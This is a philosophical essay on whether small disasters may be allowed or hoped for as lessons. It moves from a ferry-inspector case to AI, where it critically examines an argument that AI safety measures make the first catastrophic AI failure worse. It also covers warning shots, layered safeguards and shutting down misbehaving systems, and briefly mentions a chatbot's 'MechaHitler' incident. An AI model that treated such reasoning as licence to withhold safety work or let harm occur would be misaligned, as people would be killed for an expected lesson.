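Threshold deontologists hold that moral constraints stop applying when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes two versions of this view. The simpler one sets a single level of awfulness above which no constraint holds. In the other, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

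Other philosophers describe such cases in terms of rights. A person has a lesser-evil justification for infringing someone's rights if doing so would prevent harm great enough to outweigh them. In the standard example, most philosophers who accept constraints think that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but doesn't have to. Helen Frowe argues that in nearly all such cases, anyone with a lesser-evil justification must act on it. If Frowe is right, and if this also applies to allowing harm, an inspector with such a justification would have to let the passengers drown, even if she objected on grounds of conscience.

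Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, objects that any threshold is arbitrary. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) explains his worry that philosophers add thresholds to save their theory from devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in the theory explains them. If it is permissible to let 20 people drown to save 2,000, why not to save 1,900? Alexander also points out an odd result just below the threshold. If the threshold were 2,000 and 1,999 people were in danger on the large ferries, the inspector could apparently make her plan permissible by selling one more ticket.

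The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks. People can't say exactly how many hairs make a man bald, but they can tell that some men are bald. McNaughton makes a similar point about horrendous harms, which he thinks fall well outside the grey area where reasonable people disagree. The ticket example is more troubling. A threshold deontologist could answer that people may not count those they themselves put in danger, but that rule would also need an explanation.

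Someone who thinks doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it should expect a lower threshold for allowing it. But the threshold rises again if a plan that needs the victims' deaths is also harder to justify, and if an inspector has a special duty to prevent those deaths. There is no agreed way to combine these considerations. In the ferry case this hardly matters, because the sinking would kill 20 people and prevent 40 expected deaths, only two for each person killed, even before subtracting the victims or accounting for backlash. A threshold low enough to permit that would scarcely be a constraint. Foot's beggar would still have a serious complaint if research on his body saved two people.

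### When everyone's life is at stake

The calculation changes greatly if the larger disaster is human extinction. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and the smaller disaster would kill one million. Judged by expected deaths, the smaller disaster is worth allowing if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. Even the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If that catastrophe were extinction, a disaster that killed a million people would be worth allowing by this measure if it removed little more than a tenth of the risk.

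Counting future generations lowers the required reduction in risk much further. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate of how many people could still live on Earth. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. If the test counts all those future lives as lost in an extinction, a disaster that kills a million people passes it by lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten billion.

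Critics object that this reasoning would permit almost anything on slight evidence. Suppose a disaster that kills a million people will either lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, through uptake, or raise it by the same amount, through backlash. Someone who thinks uptake has a 51% chance and backlash 49% should expect the risk to fall by 0.02 percentage points. Even counting only people alive today, that reduction would save more than a million lives in expectation, so the reasoning would favor allowing the disaster. She would be letting a million people die on a guess barely better than a coin toss, and people with other agendas could make the same guess about almost any atrocity.

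The writer Phil Torres has made a broader charge of this kind against longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. Torres argues that people who expect an almost infinitely valuable future may come to think nearly any present harm is justified. Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, replied that Torres had quoted such calculations without the assumptions behind them, and that Bostrom is not a consequentialist. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted her reply with a rebuttal after nearly every point and noted that she was defending her employer's views.

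Balwit has a point, because a claim about which outcome would be best doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring it about. But some longtermists have tried to connect the two. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, describes how Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill appeal to the principle that constraints tend to matter little when the stakes are very high. In a later version of their paper, they limit the argument to decisions that involve no serious constraint, such as where to give money. MacAskill has also said that he accepts constraints against violating people's rights. So their argument does not support letting a million people die, though a reader who accepts the earlier principle might reasonably wonder why it doesn't.

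Ord's practical reply in *The Precipice* is that people must never give in to feeling entitled to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act. He warns that one person acting without integrity could damage the whole cause. This is good advice, and it fits the evidence that people in the inspector's position tend to be too hopeful about uptake. But Ord's warning about damage to the cause depends on consequences, so it would not apply if nobody ever found out.

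A threshold offers firmer protection, depending on whose lives count towards it. Suppose a person may let someone die as a lesson only if this saves at least 100 others in expectation. If only people alive today count, a disaster that killed a million would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1.25 percentage points. The 51% guess implies a far smaller reduction, and even if uptake were certain, lowering the risk by one point would not be enough. But if Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people count in full, the required reduction falls to one in 100 million, far less than the guess implies.

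There are reasons not to count future people in full. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have rights against us, but that these are less stringent than the rights of people alive now, other things being equal. McNaughton's distinction between averting a catastrophe and improving a good situation could also matter. Saving 8 billion people from death clearly averts a catastrophe, but ensuring that trillions more come into existence may be closer to improving a good situation, since people who are never born do not suffer from missing out. Longtermists such as Ord would answer that the loss of humanity's whole future is a large part of what makes extinction so bad. Even if they are right, they could still deny that this weakens the claims of the million people who would die in the smaller disaster.

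## Hoping for a disaster and being glad of one

Suppose the inspector signs the detention order and sends the harbour master to stop the small ferry. She has done her duty, so nobody can accuse her of letting the passengers die. But she hopes he will arrive too late. Many people would think less of her for this, even though her hope has no effect on whether he arrives in time.

People who say the world needs a disaster may have any of four attitudes to it. A patient who will die without a donor heart could have the same four attitudes to a donor's death, and most of us sympathise with him more easily.

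| Attitude | The inspector | The heart patient |
|---|---|---|
| Malice: wanting the disaster for itself | She wants the passengers to drown because she hates them | He wants a stranger to die, whether or not he gets the heart |
| Instrumental hope: wanting it for its results | She wants the ferry to sink so that the minister will ground the fleet | He hears that the roads are icy and hopes for a fatal crash |
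| Conditional hope: wanting any disaster that must come to be small and early | She hopes that if one of the ships is going to sink, it will be the small one, and soon | He hopes that one of the people who will die this month anyway will be a match |
| Gladness afterwards | With the fleet in dry dock, she is glad that the small ferry sank | He wakes after the operation and is glad that a heart came in time |

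Hardly anyone who talks about instructive disasters feels malice, but it is harder to tell instrumental hope from conditional hope. One test is to imagine that the inspector hears only that the small ferry has reached port safely. She will be relieved for the 20 passengers if she had only been comparing two possible sinkings, but disappointed if she had wanted the sinking for its results.

The patient can hope for a heart without wanting any extra deaths, because people die every day whatever he hopes. But if his blood group and size are so unusual that only one person in the country could be his donor, and she is healthy, then hoping for a heart means hoping that she dies. The inspector is in much the same position, since she knows which ferry has to sink and can see who is on it. She also can't tell herself that some ship was bound to sink, because on the earlier figures the large ferries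 have a 90% chance of coming to no harm.

### How transplant patients feel about the donor

Organ recipients often feel more than gladness. *The psychosocial adjustment of kidney recipients across donation contexts*, a study of recipients' own accounts, found that recipients of kidneys from deceased donors were prone to sadness about the death and often imagined the family's loss in detail. The study links this partly to survivors' guilt, which earlier research had traced to a feeling that someone had to die for the recipient to live.

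In *'You have got a foreign body in there'*, some kidney recipients worried about what had happened to the donor and the donor's family, and others felt guilty towards patients who had waited longer. One who had received a kidney quickly kept asking what made the people still on the list any different. *The experiences of adult heart, lung, and heart-lung transplantation recipients*, a review of 24 papers, found that recipients almost always describe gratitude to donors and satisfaction at being alive, along with some distress.

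The donor would have died whether or not anyone needed the organ, so recipients have no reason to feel responsible for the death. But they benefited from it, and their sadness may be a way of acknowledging that. These studies are better evidence about gladness than about hope, because the people in them already had their organs. Someone who had hoped icy roads would lead to a donor might also not tell an interviewer. Still, recipients can evidently be glad to be alive while mourning the donor.

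### Hurka on loving good and hating evil

The philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of virtue helps to explain what might be wrong with a hope that changes nothing. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), he starts with things that are good or evil in themselves, such as pleasure and pain. He adds that it is good to love what is good for its own sake and to hate what is evil for its own sake, and evil to do the reverse. "Loving" something includes wanting it, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. Virtues are the good attitudes of this kind, and vices are the evil ones.

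On this view, an attitude can be bad even if it has no effects. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell cites Hurka in the comments on his blog post *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) and adds that an attitude can be bad even if it rests on a mistake. Someone who enjoys what he believes is another person's suffering is vicious even if nobody is suffering. Likewise, a malicious inspector would be no better if the ferry turned out to be sound.

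On Hurka's account, malice is a vice, but wanting an evil only for its results doesn't seem to be. The inspector who hopes for the sinking in this way loves something good, the lives of the people on the large ferries, and wants the sinking only because it might save them. However, Hurka also thinks our attitudes should be in proportion to the goods and evils they concern, and he counts indifference to a serious evil as a vice. The inspector is callous if she looks forward to the sinking and feels nothing about the 20 passengers, but she may have no vice at all if she dreads their deaths and strongly wishes the minister would act without them. The patient who hopes for a crash does worse by this standard because he puts his own life above a stranger's, though few people would blame a dying man much for that.

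Hurka also holds that an attitude is always less good or evil than its object. So a callous hope for 20 deaths is a much smaller evil than the deaths themselves, and the compassion people feel after a sinking can't make up for it.

This account may leave out the relationship between the person who hopes and the people who would die. A father might hope that his sick daughter will not recover, because her organs would save five other children. He might hate the thought of her death as much as an impartial observer would, and value the five lives correctly. Most people would still think there was something badly wrong with his hope, because a father ought to be on his daughter's side. The passengers have a weaker claim on the inspector than a daughter has on her father, but the inspector's job is to be on their side.

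### Preferring what one must not bring about

Many people who accept moral constraints assume they may still want an outcome that a constraint forbids them to bring about. In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, Chappell imagines a newspaper report about someone who really had to choose between letting a trolley kill five people and pushing one person in front of it to save them. Chappell thinks a decent reader who didn't yet know what happened would hope that the chooser had pushed, even if pushing was wrong, provided that nothing worse followed.

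Some consequentialists use such preferences to argue that the killing is permissible after all. The essay *What a way to go* describes two possible worlds. In one, five hospital patients die for lack of organs. In the other, a freak wind blows a razor-sharp wire across the path of a passer-by, which cuts off his head, and his organs save all five. Most readers will prefer the world with the wire. God then lets you choose between the worlds, first by pressing a button and later by fixing the wire in place yourself. The essay finds no morally relevant difference between these choices and concludes that you should fix the wire. But a person can prefer the world with the wire and still object to pressing the button, because the preference does nothing to the passer-by, whereas pressing the button decides that he will die.

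Kieran Setiya, an American-based philosopher, comes at the matter from the opposite direction in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018). He argues roughly as follows:

1. You should not kill one person to prevent five other killings.
2. In general, if you should not harm one person in a way that will benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either.
3. So bystanders, as well as the person who could do the killing, should prefer that the five killings happen.
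4. This preference does not depend on who would do the killing. A theory can therefore tell people always to bring about the outcome that everyone should prefer, and still forbid them to kill.

Setiya calls such a theory consequentialist, so in his sense consequentialists need not kill. Chappell thinks the label is wrong, because people seem to prefer the five killings only after judging that killing the one would be wrong.

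Premise 3 sounds odd because it ranks five deaths as better than one. In a passage Chappell quotes in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Setiya defends it by considering how the situation develops over time. Once five people are going to die unless someone saves them by killing an innocent stranger, "the damage has been done", ethically speaking, and killing the stranger makes things worse. Setiya also accepts that we should prefer two random killings to one killing that prevents five.

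### Chappell's argument against constraints

Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, agrees with Setiya that people who accept constraints should want others to respect them, but argues that this gives us a reason to reject constraints. An excerpt from a draft, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), sets out the argument. Five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a sixth man might be able to stop them by killing a sixth victim. There are four possible outcomes:

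- Five Killings: he does nothing, and the five die.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: he kills one person, and the five live.
- Failed Prevention: he kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- Six Killings: he kills one person for fun, and the five die too.

The argument then goes:

1. If an act is wrong, the agent should prefer not to do it.
2. Bystanders should also prefer that he not do it.
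3. So anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings must prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention. "Vastly" means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes.
5. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, because killing with a good motive is no worse than killing for fun.
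6. It follows that Five Killings is vastly preferable to Six Killings. But they differ by only one ordinary murder, so this is false.

If each ordinary murder has a badness of 1, Five Killings scores 5 and Six Killings scores 6, so Failed Prevention scores at most 6. If One Killing to Prevent Five scores more than 5, it is better than Failed Prevention by less than the badness of one murder, even though the five people live in the first case and die in the second. Chappell makes the same complaint about Setiya's defence, that if the damage was done when the murderers threatened the five, saving them achieves very little.

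One reply is to deny premise 2 and say that only the agent has to prefer not to kill. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell makes fun of this with a bystander who shouts "Push!" at a man on a footbridge, but refuses to push anyone himself because it would be wrong. Yet according to his later post *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, nearly every deontologist (someone who accepts constraints) who has commented on the paper gives this reply. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists agreed with the reply. Chappell calls their view "quiet" deontology because its supporters have no reason to want anyone else to follow it.

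Others also reject premise 1. Chappell's *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021) discusses Howard Nye, David Plunkett and John Ku, who think a person should hope to act wrongly in such a case, because it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to care more about following reason than about saving lives. Chappell responds that a constraint can't matter much if we should all hope people will break it. A dieter can feel drawn to chocolate cake, but if she thinks it would be better on the whole to eat it, she should give up the diet.

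A defender of constraints might also deny that all four outcomes can be ranked on a single scale. Before the sixth man acts, the question is whether he may use an innocent person to save five others. Once he has killed her, that question no longer arises, and whether the five survive matters as much as five lives ever do. This reply keeps premise 4 but gives up the idea that outcomes have a fixed ranking, regardless of what choices people still have. That seems easier to accept than saying it hardly matters whether five people live.

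### The inspector who hopes to fail

The inspector on the pier doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she isn't hoping that anyone will act wrongly. She has signed the order, and the harbour master is running as fast as he can. If he is too late, the ferry will sink even though both of them did everything they should. Chappell considers a case in which lightning, rather than a person, kills one man and thereby saves five. He thinks this would be better than five deaths, because fewer people would die and nobody would wrong anyone. One commenter objects to what he infers from this case, but agrees that it should matter to us whether an agent or lightning does the killing. So even Setiya's premise 2 doesn't imply that the inspector's hope is wrong. It would imply that it is wrong to hope the harbour master will see what a sinking could achieve and slow down on purpose.

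The inspector can also try to do something without wanting to succeed. A defence lawyer may do everything she can for a client she believes is guilty while privately hoping that the jury convicts him. A reader commenting on *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* gives the example of a bodyguard who must protect his client from a small harm when he could have protected a stranger from a much larger one. It seems appropriate for him to regret this. Like the bodyguard, the inspector has taken on a duty to particular people, which may stop her from doing what would help others more.

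The inspector's hope does not permit her to stand back if a colleague decides to let the ferry sail. Chappell thinks quiet deontologists should not stop someone else from producing the better outcome. If onlookers could vote on whether a robot should push a man off the footbridge, he says, the quiet deontologists should abstain and let a utilitarian's vote decide. But the reader who gave the bodyguard example suggests there could also be a constraint against letting someone die as a means. If the inspector accepted that constraint, she would have to overrule her colleague, though she might wish she had not been there to do so.

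Whether she has any reason to hope to fail depends on what she would do if she succeeded. On the earlier figures, stopping the ferry and publicising the near miss would save more lives than a sinking. If she believes those figures, she should hope that the harbour master gets there in time, and arrange for reporters to cover the near miss. Hoping to fail makes sense only if she expects the minister to learn much less from a near miss than those figures imply.

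### Being glad afterwards

Suppose the small ferry does sink and the minister grounds the fleet. Engineers later find that one of the large ferries would have sunk in November, and a woman who had a ticket for that crossing realises that she owes her life to the earlier wreck. Can she be glad that it happened?

The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace examines this kind of gladness in *The View from Here* (2013). He uses "affirm" to mean being glad of something on balance. He argues that if we affirm something unconditionally, we must also affirm whatever had to happen for it to exist. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A girl of 14 decides to have a child when she would have done much better to wait. Years later she can still see that the decision was bad, but she loves her son and can't wish she had waited, because she would then have had a different child.

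Many comfortable lives depend on a history of injustice. Wallace finds it disturbing that people who affirm such a life may have to affirm the injustice too, although nothing about it deserves to be affirmed. He does not think their gladness justifies the injustice.

The woman with the ticket is in an easier position than the young mother. Her survival required someone to ground the fleet, but the minister could have done that when he read the inspector's letter, before the small ferry sank. Then she and the 20 passengers would all be alive. She can be wholeheartedly glad to be alive and still wish that he had acted then. Most people saved by a lesson are in this position, since somebody could usually have learned it in a less harmful way.

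The question is harder for a child whose parents met at the memorial service, because she would not exist if the ferry had reached port. Wallace's argument implies that if she affirms her life unconditionally, she can't regret the sinking on balance. That seems too strict, because she could love her life and believe it would have been better if the 20 victims had lived, without having a settled view about which should outweigh the other.

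Being glad of a disaster need not wrong its victims, because people can be glad of it without approving of what anyone did. A reader of *The Cost of Constraints* describes two boys who recklessly throw a stone and injure a woman's knee. She rests at home instead of going to a cave where she would have caught a virus that would have killed all 150 people in her tribe. If the tribe ever found out, they could be glad of the injury and still punish the boys.

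The woman with the ticket would wrong the victims if she treated her survival as justifying the disaster, for instance by telling their relatives that it was worth it or that the operator should go free. The passengers did not agree to give their lives for hers, and she can't accept the exchange on their behalf. She could instead be glad that, once they had died, the minister at least learned something. Bereaved families often want lessons to be learned too, and campaign for safer ships so that nobody else will die as their relatives did.

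### Hoping for AI disasters

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who doubts that the public would recognise an AI accident for what it was, also objects to hoping for one. She says that people on her own side have told her countless times that they "just have to hope for warning shots". She finds this awful because her work is meant to prevent disasters, and she thinks it is callous to hope for one because it would make that work easier. She also thinks such hope distracts campaigners, who end up dwelling on the good that might come from their own failure.

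Elmore's charge of callousness is fair against some of the people she criticizes. Nobody knows who would die in a future AI accident, which makes it easy to think of the deaths only as a way to win an argument. But someone who dreads the accident, works to prevent it and hopes only that any failure will be small is not callous. Her complaint about distraction applies more widely. Campaigners who expect a disaster to persuade people may put off the tedious work of persuading them now, and Elmore thinks people would draw the right lesson from a disaster only if campaigners had already done that work.

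One reader of Elmore's essay replied that people could avoid the moral discomfort by hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when the public and policymakers are unusually willing to listen. Such moments don't have to involve a disaster. Elmore's own example of a successful warning shot is the release of ChatGPT, which frightened her into changing careers. The reader also thought that people who expect such moments should prepare for them, for example by having policy proposals ready.

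This is a good reply if the person would be just as happy with a harmless event. If she believes that only deaths will make governments listen, then "window of opportunity" is a euphemism for the deaths. She can test this by imagining that engineers stop a serious AI accident at the last minute and the newspapers ignore it. If her first feeling is disappointment, she was hoping for the accident.

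### Whether hope makes people less careful

The inspector's hope can affect whether the ferry sinks, and so whether the minister learns anything, only by changing what she does. It might perhaps lead her to look less closely at a weld or to ring the harbour master five minutes later. Her carelessness wouldn't be limited to ferries whose loss would be instructive. Suppose she examines 100 faulty ships during her career, and her hope leads her to miss two that she would otherwise have stopped. If both sink, killing 20 people each, 40 people die, quite possibly in wrecks from which nobody learns anything new.

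People can do a job well while hoping to fail at it. Military doctors treat wounded enemies, and defence lawyers win cases they would rather lose. But if a defence lawyer is lazy, the client may complain or a court may hear an appeal, whereas an inspector often works alone under the hull. She is also more likely to be careless than to do anything she would recognise as sabotage. As with her estimate of uptake, she may find it easier to believe what suits her, such as that a crack is too small to matter.

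Transplant surgeons can face a similar conflict, because a surgeon may have a patient who will live only if someone else dies soon. Since 1968, the American model law on organ donation has barred the doctor who certifies a donor's death from taking part in removing or transplanting the organs, so it does not rely on surgeons to keep their hopes from affecting their judgement. An inspector who notices that she is hoping for a sinking could likewise ask a colleague to check the hull. If there is no colleague, she can photograph every weld before the ferry leaves, so that someone else can see whether she missed anything.

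## The argument that safety measures make the first AI failure worse

A person who lets a small disaster happen for the sake of its lesson relies on people learning from it. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024) sets out an argument that doesn't seem to rely on this. It begins with a rock climber who you are certain will fall before she reaches the top. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will fall from higher up and may die, so you shouldn't give it to her.

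The three philosophers think people who work on AI safety may be in the same position. They assume that an AI system is becoming more powerful and will fail at some point. Safety measures postpone the first failure until the system can do more damage. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that, on these assumptions, safety efforts have "negative expected utility", meaning that on average they do more harm than good. They present this partly as a puzzle, because the conclusion seems so implausible, but they are disturbed by how hard it is to refute.

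The ferry's sinking can save lives only through how people respond to the news. The climber's early fall is better than a later one simply because she falls from a lower height, even if no one learns from it.

### The four premises

The argument doesn't depend on knowing exactly how bad each fall would be. There might be spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, so that a high fall sometimes does less damage than a low one. It is enough that higher falls do more damage on average. Applied to AI, the premises are roughly these:

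1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more power you expect AI to have at its first failure, the worse the outcome you expect.
3. Comparison: you expect AI to have more power at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. Common Decency: you shouldn't do anything that you expect to make the outcome worse.

It follows that you shouldn't provide safety.

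Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. An AI accident that killed 500 people would not count, so the argument doesn't directly concern measures that only prevent accidents of that size. In the climber example, they define a failure as a fall to the ground that kills her, which is awkward because the four-foot fall that you are supposed to prefer then isn't a failure. They say that other definitions would also work, though they call the choice "delicate".

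The argument applies only where a safety measure lets the dangerous thing grow. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more skilled. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines use bigger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash, but hardly anyone thinks this outweighs the benefits of flying.

Safety work might also speed up the deployment of AI. According to *legible vs illegible ai safety problems*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, solving the problems that company leaders and governments can see removes their reason to wait, so they deploy advanced AI sooner. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems those leaders can't see. Inchul Yum, in a 2024 article whose abstract is listed on PhilArchive, worries instead that if AI is easy to align with its users' goals, terrorists can easily align it with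 theirs. Yum's argument doesn't depend on the first failure coming later.

### Whether safety can keep up

Optimists deny that failure is certain. To answer the argument, it is not enough for them to show that safety measures reduce the number of disasters, because the longer the next disaster takes to happen, the more powerful the AI will be. Suppose there will be at most one failure, which is certain to happen and kill 10,000 people without safety measures, but would kill a million if it happened despite them. The measures then save lives on average only if they cut the chance of failure to below 1%. If there is no limit to the damage AI might do, the measures have to be arbitrarily close to perfect.

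Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that anyone could achieve this. The first, Bottlenecking, is that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as the engineer who writes the code or the switch that cuts the power. The second, the Perfection Barrier, is that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. A bullseye that takes up a tenth of a dartboard may be more than ten times as hit-resistant as the whole board, whereas doing damage requires no aim. The third, Equilibrium Fluctuation, is their reply to people who hope that powerful AI will help to keep us safe. Even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, the balance between them will vary by chance. Safety may usually be ahead, but a single lapse is enough for disaster, and the later it comes, the more damage it will do.

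Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite this work and accept that bottlenecks prevent any technique from being arbitrarily reliable, but they think a combination of techniques could be extremely reliable. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, and any one of them would be enough to prevent a disaster, they all fail together only once in ten billion. But if they all fail in the same circumstances, for example because they all rely on one company's willingness to switch off a profitable system, the chance is still one in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail in the same ways.

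Even a small risk becomes a near certainty if it stays constant for long enough, but at one in 1,000 a year, the chance of a failure reaches 50% only after nearly 700 years. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Bottlenecking is a reason to think the risk can't keep halving forever, but it doesn't show where the risk would stop falling.

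In two models of AI development from late 2026, safety research can reduce the risk of failure, not just postpone it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), danger rises with capability, but safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each level, but also keeps AI at each dangerous level for longer, and whether delay reduces the risk depends on which effect is larger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar assumption about knowledge and points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. It also cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed. Even at that figure, catastrophe is not certain, and safety research might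 raise the 25% chance of avoiding it.

### Limiting the damage

Cappelen and colleagues use "Mitigation" for the reply that AI will fail but we can try to make the failure less harmful. They don't object to ordinary measures of this kind. For example, they think that if an AI system is going to infect Alice with a dangerous virus tomorrow, someone should develop an antiviral.

They doubt that mitigation would help much against a final catastrophe, because it would face the same three obstacles. People who respond to disasters are fallible too, and undoing damage takes more precision than causing it. Anyone can throw a rock into a pond, for example, but cancelling the ripple is very hard. Some harm, such as death, can't be undone at all.

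Mitigation might even increase the average damage by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage is the square of the number of years before AI fails. If it is certain to fail in year 5, the damage is 25. If it is equally likely to fail in year 2 or year 8, the average time is the same, but the average damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. But it isn't clear why mitigation would spread out the possible dates of failure instead of bringing them closer together.

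Cappelen and colleagues concede that someone could fix handles to the rock, which would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell. She might come to less harm despite falling from a greater height. Many AI safety measures could be more like handles than chalk. For instance, a method for detecting misbehavior might make companies more willing to use an AI system but also help them shut it down in time.

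### Whether the early failure has to teach anything

Cappelen and colleagues use the name Holism for another group of replies, which are based on everything that follows the first failure as well as the failure itself. One version is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, but they consider this a dangerous gamble. Another comes from their own example, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Someone who cared only about making the first attack as small as possible would therefore not save the village. That is clearly wrong, because the town and the city will be destroyed either way, and saving the village reduces the total from 432,000 deaths to 430,000.

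They answer that with AI, nobody can be sure the larger disasters will happen regardless. If the terrorist might fail to destroy the town, losing the village could make that failure more likely, perhaps because the townspeople would take more precautions. The loss of the village would then be an instructive disaster. If it made both later attacks less likely by the same amount, letting the village burn would save lives on balance only if that amount exceeded 2,000 ÷ 430,000, or about half a percentage point.

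They also suggest that preventing accidents could make the final catastrophe happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more investment. An early failure might frighten investors away. This again depends on how people respond to the failure, even if their response is closer to panic than to understanding.

This dependence is easy to miss in the climber's case, because falling ends her climb. In the ferry calculation's terms, q₀ (the chance of the larger disaster without the smaller one) is 1 for the climber, and q₁ (the chance with it) is 0, since she can't fall from a great height once she is lying on the ground with broken bones. If she could resume the climb where she left off, an early fall would only add broken bones to the later, fatal fall. Cappelen and colleagues classify Holism as an attack on the Comparison premise, but the village example doesn't challenge that premise,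 since saving the village does make the first attack bigger. Getting Worse fails instead, because a smaller first disaster doesn't mean fewer deaths overall unless it affects the later ones.

After an AI failure that killed 10,000 people, developers would still have most of their computers and would still know how to build the system. Suppose a failure in year 1 kills 10,000 people, a failure in year 2 kills 20,000, and so on for ten years. Without safety measures, AI fails every year and kills 550,000 people in all. If safety measures prevent every other failure, starting with year 1, the first failure kills 20,000 people instead of 10,000, but the total falls to 300,000. Cappelen and colleagues argue that looking at many climbs only strengthens their case, because if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. That would hold if each climb started from the ground and the number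 of climbs stayed the same, but it doesn't follow if developers resume where they left off and safety measures also reduce the number of failures.

An early failure could avert a later one without teaching anybody anything, by destroying the necessary chips or bankrupting the company responsible, much as a small forest fire removes the fuel for a big one. But several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and the others would have to stop too, most likely because governments had learned from the failure. So in practice the argument depends on people learning something, or at least changing what they do. If the later failure would kill everyone, a very slight change for the better could be enough to outweigh the harm of the early failure, but an equally slight backlash would make the early failure a net loss.

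The idea that people learn from disasters can also support giving the climber her chalk. In the version of Holism that concerns learning from failure, a climber may learn little from a minor fall but has to change her ways if she breaks an ankle. If safety measures make the first AI failure more severe, developers might therefore learn more from it. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider an extreme form of this reply, on which the first failure would end all climbing for ever with safety measures but would be too mild to do so without them. They call this "somewhat naive" and admit that they have no knock-down argument against it.

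If it is naive to expect a terrible failure to end AI development, it seems at least as naive to expect a milder one to end it. Cappelen and Hawthorne could answer that the milder failure need only slow development or redirect it. That may be true, but history doesn't settle whether smaller or larger disasters have more effect. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed far fewer people than COVID-19 but led more quickly to preventive rules. *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein, does connect small accidents to an end to AI development, by suggesting that people use AI accidents to press for a ban.

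### Helping the climber down

You could also persuade the climber to come down. The equivalent for AI is to stop developing more powerful systems. That is a safety measure too, but the Comparison premise is false of it, because a halt doesn't make AI more powerful by the time it first fails. Cappelen and colleagues would probably agree, since they mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. If so, their target is safety work that allows development to continue. But even if giving the climber chalk is worse than giving her none, it doesn't follow that you may stand back and let her fall. As with the ferry, a less harmful option might work just as well, so you would have to try talking her down first.

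Giving up ordinary safety research could also make a halt to AI development less likely. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), much of this research tries to establish how dangerous new systems are, so that people can tell when development is about to go beyond what they know how to make safe. The results are useful only if someone can then stop or slow development, which the paper calls "capability restraint". If researchers abandoned this work to bring on an early failure, developers would lose a warning that might have made them stop before anyone died.

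Developers may not heed such warnings. One commenter on the LessWrong post notes that about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders will deploy AI despite visible problems, solving those problems won't speed up deployment much, which weakens one reason for withholding safety measures. But leaders who ignore visible problems may also carry on after an accident, in which case an early failure would not prevent a larger one.

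### Who falls and who benefits

Common Decency is a demanding form of the principle that one should minimise expected harm, and it allows no constraint against letting some people die to produce a better outcome. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some philosophers reject the premise as a general rule, and they mention the example of a promise that you expect to make things worse if you keep it. But they think it "a bit desperate" to make this the main reply to their argument. They have a point, since someone who rejects only this premise still has to accept that safety measures make things worse on average, which would alarm anyone working on them.

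The climber's case makes the premise look safer than it is, because the person who breaks her bones is also the person whose life is saved. She might even thank you later for keeping the chalk. The 10,000 or more people killed in an early AI failure would die mostly for the benefit of others. If the later disaster would have killed everyone, they would lose only the years in between, but that disaster is a forecast and their deaths would be certain.

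If governments will stop AI development only after thousands of people have died, withholding safety measures would also use these people as a means, because the plan works only if they die. If the early failure is supposed to help only because AI is still weak when it fails, their deaths are a side effect.

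## AI accidents as warning shots

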